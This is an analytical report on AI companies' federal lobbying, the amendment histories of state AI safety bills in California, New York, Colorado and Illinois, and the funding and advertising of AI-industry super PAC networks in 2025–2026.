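Only OpenAI and Anthropic were still increasing their lobbying spending quickly in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia's lobbying budget rose sevenfold in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, then held roughly steady through June 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as the $5.8 million that Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier. Meta still spent nearly twice as much in the second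 quarter as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

POGO's figures don't fit this table. If $7.5 million was 22 percent more than the second-quarter total, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. By the same arithmetic, they spent about $4.7 million in the third quarter of 2025. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives second-quarter amounts that add up to only $4.42 million.

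The missing $1.7 million probably comes from outside lobbying firms. When Anthropic hires a firm, the firm reports the payment in its own filing and names Anthropic as the client. Anthropic must include the same payment in its own total, so adding the two reports counts it twice. Legis1, a company that sells lobbying data, reached a total of $4.94 million for Anthropic since March 2023 by adding $3.92 million from the company's own reports to $1.02 million from outside firms. Part of the $1.02 million belongs in the sum because Anthropic filed no reports of its own until 2024, but the rest is double counting. Legis1 warns that totals also differ because companies amend their reports and compilers treat subsidiaries differently.

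If POGO counted the same way each quarter, its growth rates are more reliable than its totals. Applying the 22 percent rise to $4.42 million gives about $5.4 million for the third quarter, which may be closer to what the three companies paid.

### Who lobbied for preemption

Overriding state AI rules was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). OpenAI and Google pushed for a moratorium on state AI rules, which the Senate rejected that July, while Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner. Anthropic also disclosed its lobbying on the moratorium more clearly than OpenAI did. It spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 and listed the budget bill's AI provisions among its subjects, as Axios reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025).

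Anthropic opposed a moratorium on state AI laws but not every kind of federal override. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the *New York Times* in June 2025 that a ten-year freeze was "far too blunt an instrument". He proposed a federal transparency standard that could eventually supersede state laws, whereas some groups want only a federal minimum.

As Congress stalled, OpenAI turned to the states. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the company's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, was pursuing what he called "reverse federalism", which meant persuading states to pass safety laws that the industry could accept. If enough states passed similar laws, OpenAI would have something close to a national standard without an act of Congress. Federal lobbying reports would show little of the campaign's cost.

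Much of the recent growth concerns other matters. Anthropic lobbied on its early 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable military uses of its models, and on the Commerce Department's June export controls, which led to its models going offline. Nvidia named bills on chip exports and remote access to chips, and stated under several other headings that it had no specific legislation to report. Meta's first-quarter list included encryption, election integrity and digital services taxes, according to Quiver Quantitative, a site for investors. AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

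Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence, included anyone whose disclosures mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, so the total also covers the AI industry's opponents. One of them, the Recording Industry Association of America, represents record companies in copyright disputes with AI developers. It spent $1.9 million on copyright, AI and trade in the second quarter of 2025, more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

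Anthropic, which backed SB 53 and the Illinois act, has outspent OpenAI on federal lobbying in every quarter since the spring of 2025. Meta and Google have much larger lobbying budgets than either, but nobody outside those two companies can tell how much of the money went to fighting safety rules. POGO quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the lobbying reports don't support a claim that strong.

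### What lobbying buys

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006) proposed that lobbyists mostly help politicians who already agree with them, contrary to the common view that companies pay to change politicians' minds. In their model, a legislator has several goals and too little staff time to pursue them all. Lobbyists provide research, draft text and vote counts for one of those goals, so the legislator can get more done on it with the same staff.

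Suppose a House office has 100 staff hours and would normally spend 50 on an AI bill and 50 on a housing bill. A company that supports the AI bill offers the equivalent of 40 hours of drafting and analysis. The office can now put 90 hours of work into the AI bill without taking any from housing, or it can move some of its own hours to housing and still do more on AI than before. An office that opposes the bill has no use for the offer. The company's help makes the AI bill more likely to advance without changing anyone's opinion of it.

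This kind of help is valuable when few congressional staff understand the subject, as with frontier AI. It is also hard for voters to see, because voting records don't show whose lobbyists wrote a bill's definitions or which bills stalled because nobody offered to help. Many lobbyists know from experience what an office needs. All three new lobbyists Anthropic registered in early 2026 had worked in Congress or the White House, and one had left a House office that January.

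Hall and Deardorff's theory assumes that lobbyists can get access to legislators. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) tested how money affects that access. A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. All the prospective attendees were campaign donors, but the researchers randomly varied whether the request called them "local campaign donors" or only "local constituents". When the request mentioned donations, 12.5 percent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent when it did not.

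Because the researchers assigned the wording at random, the difference is good evidence that donations help people get meetings. However, the percentages represent only about a dozen senior meetings, and the study measured who got a meeting, not what the legislator did afterwards. It also tested ordinary donors, not companies that already employ professional lobbyists. For AI companies, the study suggests that contributions and lobbying may work better together, so lobbying costs alone could understate what a company gets for its money.

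The evidence that money decides policy is weaker. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 randomly sampled issues in Washington between 1999 and 2002 and drew on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent of the issues, while the side with more senior government officials among its allies won on 78 percent. Policy had not changed on nearly 70 percent of the issues after two years, or on about 60 percent after four.

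Baumgartner and colleagues suggested two reasons for the weak link. Rich and poor groups often work on the same side of an issue, which evens out the two sides' resources. Existing policy also reflects past contests that wealthy groups tended to win, so those groups often need only to prevent change. For this second reason, the 52 percent figure could understate the long-run power of money. The study predates super PACs and relied on the same undivided lobbying totals that make AI companies' spending hard to interpret.

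Lobbying can be profitable even when its effect is small. Karam Kang (2016) studied energy bills in Congress in 2007 and 2008 and found that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but estimated average returns of more than 130 percent because the policies were worth so much to the companies. Frontier AI developers have at least as much at stake as those companies. There is less research on whether a concentrated industry gains more political power than a competitive one. *Economic Concentration and Political Advocacy, 1999-2017* (McCarty and Shahshahani, 2021) noted that there was little systematic evidence linking economic concentration to harm to established democracies.

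The annual defence bill of December 2025 fits the pattern that Baumgartner and colleagues found. Nvidia wanted Congress to leave out the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Congress did so, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described this as a massive lobbying win. Companies that wanted the bill to override state AI laws lost. Nvidia needed Congress to do nothing, while these companies needed it to act, which could explain both results even if they all lobbied equally well.

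## Lobbying on state bills: what changed between draft and law

State legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, so readers can see when a requirement in one draft is missing from the next. Comparing drafts shows what lobbying may have changed more directly than federal spending totals do. But a company's objection is only one possible reason for a cut. The sponsor may instead have lacked votes, feared a lawsuit or found a drafting mistake.

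New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in March 2025, required a yearly outside audit and protected whistleblowers, but the version the legislature passed in June did neither. The New York State Senate published both versions under the title *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Because both clauses were gone before the vote, Governor Kathy Hochul can't have removed them in her later negotiations. This contradicts *Show Your Work* (2026), a report by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which said that New York passed the audit requirement and then removed it after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Companies may still have asked for the cuts that spring, but the drafts alone can't show whether they did.

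Better evidence of lobbying's influence comes from a company's letter requesting a specific change before lawmakers make it, suggested edits that match the final wording, or records of who met the sponsor. Timing can rule out some explanations, as it does for the audit. Even a close match between a request and the final law isn't conclusive, because a governor, a company and a university may all want the same cut.

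### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors, withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, and be able to shut down any covered model. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused such harm.

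The best-documented case of a company changing a state AI safety bill involves Anthropic, which later became the main corporate supporter of these laws. In a letter of July 23, 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if its sponsor, Scott Wiener, amended it. The company asked him to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to stop the state from penalising most violations before any harm had occurred. On August 15, an Assembly committee removed the agency and allowed penalties before harm only in cases of imminent danger. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, but not all.

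Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. OpenAI still opposed it, arguing that Congress should set the rules and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

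Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says instead that he "buckled under industry pressure". A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with enormous computing power, so the size of the models was probably not his main objection to SB 1047. But in the meantime he had asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener said he designed SB 53 to follow them, according to KQED.

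SB 53 required much less than SB 1047 from the start. When Wiener announced its new rules for frontier developers in July 2025, he ended one social media post with "No liability", as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports. According to a California State Assembly analysis from that month, a developer would have to disclose whether it could shut down its model but would not have to keep that ability. The bill did require yearly audits, starting in 2030, to check whether companies followed their own safety plans.

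Lawmakers weakened the bill in committee on August 29 and again by September 5, about a week before the session ended. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, the late amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed whistleblower protection, and limited the duty to report stolen model weights to thefts that lead to death or injury.

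Wiener's spokesman told the Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall many of the details. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but legislative officials cited an exemption in California's open records law to withhold Wiener's correspondence with companies, which could confirm it.

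The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse it publicly. The Public Press found in California records that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill. The company endorsed it just after the September cuts, and Amodei told KQED that the transparency the bill demanded "is something that Anthropic actually already does". This doesn't show that Anthropic requested the cuts, but its support for the weaker text isn't evidence that it would have accepted audits or larger fines either.

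In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European rules. SB 53 contains a much narrower version of this idea, which lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard only for incident reports.

### The RAISE Act after the June vote

A New York governor can privately negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. The governor signs the original text in exchange for lawmakers' promise to pass the agreed changes, called chapter amendments, the next year. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until December to decide on it, so opponents who had lost in the legislature had six months to lobby her.

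On December 9, Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with a near copy of SB 53. Legislators took this as a final offer, and a veto looked likely if they refused, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). They won back some provisions over the next ten days, and she signed the bill on December 19. In January the sponsors put the agreement into a new bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which became law in March. The December agreement and the March amendment match on every point in the table, so they share a column.

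| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal of December 9 | Agreed on December 19 and enacted in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety plan | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Bar on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | No |
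| Incidents that developers must report | Events that show an increased risk of severe harm | Mostly events that have already caused harm | Mostly events that have already caused harm |
| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The sponsors got their 72-hour deadline back, but it now applies to far fewer incidents. Suppose a developer discovers on Monday morning that thieves have copied the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the June bill, the developer would have had to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division by Thursday morning. Under the enacted law, the developer must report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. A spokesman for State Senator Andrew Gounardes,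 who sponsored the bill with Assembly Member Alex Bores, told the Public Press that they had considered theft by itself "enough of a red flag" to require a report.

The enacted law dropped the June bill's ban on deploying unsafe models. That ban would also have covered models that a company used only in-house, because the bill counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, testing and similar work. Under the June bill, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, while the enacted law provides only for financial penalties.

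Switching from computing costs to revenue exempted companies that spend heavily on training but sell little. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that was thought to be training large models without any revenue. The rewrite also dropped a clause on distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's output. According to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the sponsors had included the clause partly to cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

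Some changes made the law stronger. The June bill defined severe harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. The enacted law lowers the threshold to more than 50 and adds harm from models that escape human control. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The Public Press considered the New York and California laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. But New York's new oversight office could use its rulemaking power to make them diverge, for example by demanding more information about security failures. That will depend partly on the governor, who appoints the head of the office's department.

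The legislature had already cut the penalties sharply before Hochul became involved. The March draft set the maximum fine at 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and 15 percent for later violations. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced a first fine of up to $50 million. The June bill lowered that maximum to $10 million, and the December agreement with Hochul lowered it to $1 million.

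### Who lobbied Hochul, and how she explained the changes

Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator backed a campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Much of the visible spending came from the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports. New York's lobbying register is more detailed than federal reports because it includes contracts as well as totals. Transformer found that the network signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One of the firms planned to recruit people to "champion responsible AI" through petitions, social media and community outreach.

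The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the RAISE Act alone appeared more than six million times. These sums are small next to federal lobbying budgets, but they exclude individual companies' spending. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

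Industry groups asked for different things. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade associations, wanted Gov. Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. Tech:NYC, which represents New York City's technology companies, wanted the state to copy California's law. Its president, Julie Samuels, argued that if both states had the same law, "we've just created a national standard". According to WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025), lobbyists also objected to the bar on releasing unsafe models, which they called vague. Hochul's proposal granted Tech:NYC's main request and removed the bar.

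Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that lobbyists for technology companies negotiated the changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53. But Hochul's draft went further than at least one industry group had asked. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred parts of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, and the draft kept none of it. Industry demands therefore explain why the bill moved toward SB 53 better than they explain how far it moved.

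Both sides raised money for Hochul while she was deciding. Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her, according to Dayen. Bores had co-hosted one in October that brought in about $250,000. Hochul's spokeswoman said donations had no effect on government decisions. The timing of the fundraisers doesn't prove or disprove that, and because both sides raised money, it is harder to tie the outcome to either side's donations.

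In early December, Leading the Future, a super PAC network that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president help fund, began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. One person who had seen Hochul's edits told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." That is an anonymous source's guess, and pressure could plausibly also have come from President Trump, who promised an order against state AI laws the same week Hochul sent her proposal and signed it two days later. Hochul acknowledged that the order had become part of her thinking.

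In her official explanation, Hochul wrote that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Gounardes told the Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks. He said Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach, and "we could not get them to see our point of view on that".

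The sponsors publicly claimed victory. Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the law the country's strongest, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Their press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), says the act "increases fines to $3 million" for repeat violations. That is more than California's maximum but a tenth of the amount in the June version of their bill. The release does not mention that the sponsors had agreed to a rewrite.

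### Colorado's delayed law

Colorado's AI Act dealt with automated decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters, so it is not a state AI safety law. It is included here because its opponents postponed it until lawmakers replaced it. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 while expressing "reservations", and attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 regular session, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In a special session in August 2025, lawmakers moved its start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

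After xAI sued in April 2026, Colorado's attorney general said he would not enforce the law that summer while the state prepared its replacement, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it was replaced before they had to comply. The replacement drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, mostly requires companies to keep records, tell people about automated decisions and respect certain consumer rights.

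Industry criticism, the governor's doubts, the lawsuit and Trump's order all added pressure to change the act, so the outcome can't show how much lobbying contributed. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, had also sponsored the 2024 act and had no obvious wish to gut it. Whatever its cause, the delay helped the law's critics by giving them the 2026 regular session to replace the act before companies had to comply with it.

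### Illinois and the liability shield

In Illinois, OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill that State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced in February 2026. The bill would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by its model, provided the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. PPC Land described OpenAI's support as a notable shift from defending itself against restrictive bills.

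If an attacker used a model to cause mass deaths, SB 3444 would have required the victims' families to prove that the developer was reckless, meaning roughly that it knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Showing that the developer had tested the model carelessly would not have been enough, although carelessness, or negligence, is the usual ground for suing a company over an accident. Large developers already had to publish safety plans and model reports in California, so the bill's publishing condition would have required little extra work from them.

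Anthropic supported SB 3261, a rival to SB 3444, which required safety and child protection plans and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Illinois instead enacted a third bill, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which both companies backed.

SB 315 kept the kind of audit that California and New York had dropped, over the objection of TechNet, an industry coalition. TechNet argued in committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The NYU Stern Center described the opposition as a fierce technology lobby that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. The audit may have survived because two of the companies that would have to pay for it had accepted it.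 OpenAI's support also fits the strategy its chief lobbyist described that May, which was to help states pass safety laws the industry could tolerate.

### Weakened, or made workable?

Both legislatures had already passed the stronger bills, so the sponsors needed the cuts only to win over the two governors. Whether the changes were reasonable therefore depends on how good the governors' objections were. Defenders of the compromises can point out that SB 53 became law in California and SB 1047 did not. Compromise may also have been necessary to get a law in New York, where a veto was a real possibility.

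Hochul's complaint about vagueness had some basis. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", though he added that many laws have this problem. Lawmakers deleted the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, though they could have defined the term more precisely or let a regulator do so. Bores had defended the ban by citing tobacco companies, which knew that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them. He argued that a company whose own tests find an unreasonable risk shouldn't release the model. The enacted law doesn't directly address that case, so a developer can release such a model if its published plan allows it and it describes the risk honestly.

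The wish for uniform rules explains more of New York's rewrite. A company that operates in both states saves some effort if they use the same revenue test and the same definition of an incident. But uniformity doesn't require smaller fines, because a company that obeys the law pays none, and vagueness doesn't explain them either. The cut in penalties looks more like a plain concession to the industry than any other part of the rewrite.

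When New York adopted SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, it also adopted the limit that California lawmakers had added in September. If companies won that limit by lobbying in California, they got it in New York without having to lobby for it again.

Companies won changes that weakened the RAISE Act despite public support for the stronger bill. Polls found that 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the act, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received were in favour, according to the Public Press. The law kept its name, and most of the changes companies won were to definitions and thresholds, which voters rarely read.

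Industry pressure probably made both states' laws weaker than their legislatures would otherwise have accepted, and Anthropic's part in SB 1047 is better documented than any other company's. But opponents did not get the veto they wanted in New York or remove the audits from the Illinois bill. By 2026, companies that had fought state rules were more often negotiating over what those rules would contain, and in Illinois OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill that passed.

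## The industry's super PACs: who pays and how they are built

In August 2025, a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network, to help decide who holds office. Its backers promised it more than $100 million. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) names them as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine.

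Two political consultants run the network, Zac Moffatt from Republican campaigns and Josh Vlasto from Democratic ones. They planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. The first three now have AI safety laws. The network copied its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC built up a large reserve to reward allies in both parties and punish opponents, as Sledge explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

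Leading the Future says it supports candidates of either party who want a "national regulatory framework for AI", which could mean a moratorium, a replacement standard or a federal minimum. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, calls the phrase an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing AI laws. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network has backed overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard, which would amount to a moratorium.

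### How the network is built

Leading the Future is the name of both the network and its central super PAC, which collects most of the money and passes it on.

| Group | Legal form | Purpose | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Collects money and funds the other groups | About $75 million, nearly all from four people |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Advertises in Democratic races | $20 million from Leading the Future; $500,000 from Conway |
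| American Mission | Super PAC | Advertises in Republican races | $20 million from Leading the Future; $250,000 from Lonsdale's company |
| American Mission Florida | State political committee | State politics in Florida | $3 million from Leading the Future |
| Build American AI | Nonprofit | Campaigns for federal instead of state rules | Donors not public |
| Building the Future | Super PAC | Supports data centres | No donations reported up to September 30, 2026 |

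Citation Needed, Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics, describes such networks as moving funds between committees in a way that obscures their source. The funding notice on a Think Big advertisement names only Think Big. Think Big's FEC filings list Leading the Future as its main donor, and Leading the Future's filings list the people who gave the money. These filings are public, but few viewers will check them. Finding out who made the advertisement is harder, because the two party arms send most of their spending through two Delaware companies, according to a complaint described in Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

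Build American AI is a dark money group, so it does not have to disclose its donors. Building the Future, the newest of these groups, must name its donors, but it reported no donations through the end of September 2026. Hashim and Irwin found that by mid-October it had spent $400,000 supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. The money must have arrived after the reporting period closed, so voters could see the spending before they could see who had funded it.

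### Why each party has its own arm

Preemption usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the industry wants allies in both parties. But Democratic and Republican voters respond to opposite messages. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reports that Think Big told Utah voters that Ben McAdams, a Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. American Mission told Texas voters that Chris Gober, a Republican, was a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both messages.

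Because separate committees bought the two advertisements, a rival who wants to tell Democrats in Utah that McAdams's sponsor also promotes MAGA warriors has to explain how the committees are connected.

Separate arms also suit partisan donors. Conway, a major Democratic donor, gave his $500,000 to Think Big, and Lonsdale's company gave its $250,000 to American Mission, so neither gift directly helped the other party's candidates. Public First, the rival network that Anthropic helps fund, also has one super PAC for each party.

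### Four main donors

Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, according to filings that NOTUS reviewed. Their $50 million was almost all of the $50.3 million the super PAC raised that year. Perplexity, one of the backers announced at the launch, could have given the super PAC at most about $300,000 in 2025, though it could also have given to the nonprofit.

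Leading the Future raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Fortune reviewed filings and found that Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $25 million in total, as Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The two men have therefore given about two-thirds of the super PAC's money, and the Brockmans the other third.

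OpenAI is not among the donors in these filings. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman said he gave in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, calls the network "OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz-funded", which is wrong about OpenAI, judging by these filings.

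But OpenAI and the network are more closely connected than the company's statement suggests. Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's lobbying, helped found Leading the Future, according to Hashim and Irwin. Brockman also has much the same stake in AI regulation as the company he runs. OpenAI employees criticised his gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. One OpenAI leader funded the network and another helped create it, but that does not mean OpenAI paid for it.

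### How $125 million became $50.8 million

In January 2026, the network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million in cash. FEC filings released at the same time showed much less, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The table compares the two sets of figures, in millions of dollars. The last row subtracts the cash from the amount raised to give what the network would have spent.

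| | Announced | In FEC filings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised in 2025 | 125 | 50.8 | 74.2 |
| Cash at the end of 2025 | 70 | 49.6 | 20.4 |
| Implied spending in 2025 | 55 | 1.2 | 53.8 |

The announcement covered nonprofits as well as super PACs, and nonprofits don't report their receipts to the FEC. If the announced cash figure was right, Build American AI or another nonprofit probably held about $20 million.

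Nonprofit money is unlikely to explain the rest of the gap. If the network had really received $125 million and had $70 million left, it must have spent $55 million in its first few months. Its super PACs had entered two congressional races and spent only about $1.2 million, so the nonprofits would have had to spend nearly all of the other $54 million before January. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described Build American AI's planned campaign only as "multimillion-dollar."

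More likely, the $125 million included about $50 million in pledges. The Brockmans had promised a second $25 million for 2026, and Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm paid another $25 million in the first quarter. The network's next announced total, more than $140 million in April, supports this explanation. If the whole $125 million had arrived by December, the new $25 million would have brought the total to at least $150 million.

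Transfers between the groups can also inflate their combined total. Leading the Future reported receipts of $50.3 million for 2025, Think Big reported $5.5 million, and American Mission took in about $5.25 million. These figures add up to about $61 million, but that sum counts $10 million twice because Leading the Future gave that amount to its two arms. NOTUS also lists a $5 million gift from Leading the Future to Build American AI. The year-end cash figures are inconsistent with a payment that large during 2025, so the money may have moved after the year ended.

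Koltai has since presented the announced total as a filed one, citing FEC filings for the statement that the network received $125 million from Andreessen Horowitz, its founders and the Brockmans. She also reports that Leading the Future had spent about $52 million. If both figures were right, the super PAC would still have had about $73 million, but in October the whole network reported having just over $20 million. Receipts of about $75 million fit the reported spending and the October balance much better.

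Of the $52 million, $40 million went to the two party arms, which then had to spend it, so even this figure does not measure what the network spent on elections. Hashim and Irwin put that spending at $28.4 million by mid-October, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The amounts pledged may still matter to a politician deciding whether to sponsor a bill, since a threat works if people believe it. But receipts are a better measure of what donors gave, and independent expenditures better show how much was spent on reaching voters.

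### Meta's super PACs

Meta uses company money to fund its own super PACs, which focus on state politics. In August 2025 it confirmed plans for Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Particle News reported that Meta planned to spend tens of millions of dollars through it on candidates who favour AI. A month later the company announced the American Technology Excellence Project for races in other states.

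In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections, beginning in Texas and Illinois. Meta had given $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to the California group. Two newer super PACs are split by party, like Leading the Future's arms. Forge the Future Project supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats.

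Meta's $65 million is nearly as much as Leading the Future has received in total, and it could buy more because most state legislative campaigns are cheap. It is also harder to trace. Committees that work on state elections often report to state agencies, so a search of federal records alone could miss much of Meta's spending. The gifts are clearly corporate rather than personal, however, because the company itself is the donor.

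Some of this money may not be aimed at AI safety laws. States also regulate social media, children's privacy and data centres, and Meta has a large stake in all three. A legislator who owes Meta a favour could return it on any of these issues.

Campaign Legal Center's total of more than $180 million in AI political giving may include Meta's gifts. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million of that sum, and Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit. Adding Meta's $65 million makes exactly $180 million, but the match may be a coincidence because the Center also lists other donors, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

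The $180 million counts donations, not spending, and more than a fifth of it came from Anthropic, which supports state AI safety laws. It therefore can't serve as a measure of the money spent against those laws. AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures from White's tracker that Stan reported after the election.

### What the advertisements talked about

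Most of this money paid for advertising. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. The two opposing advertisements about MAGA did not, and neither did two from Public First's party arms that took opposite positions on Trump.

The pattern goes back to one of the network's first advertisements. American Mission's spot for Gober called him a "Trump conservative", and its closest reference to AI was a phrase about "promoting American technology investment" to beat China, according to a CNN report carried by KION, a local television station. In February 2026, NBC News reported that the AI groups' main campaigns left out the issue they cared about most. By mid-March, American Mission had become the biggest AI-related spender in Texas, where The Texas Tribune (2026) also found advertisements that did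 not mention AI.

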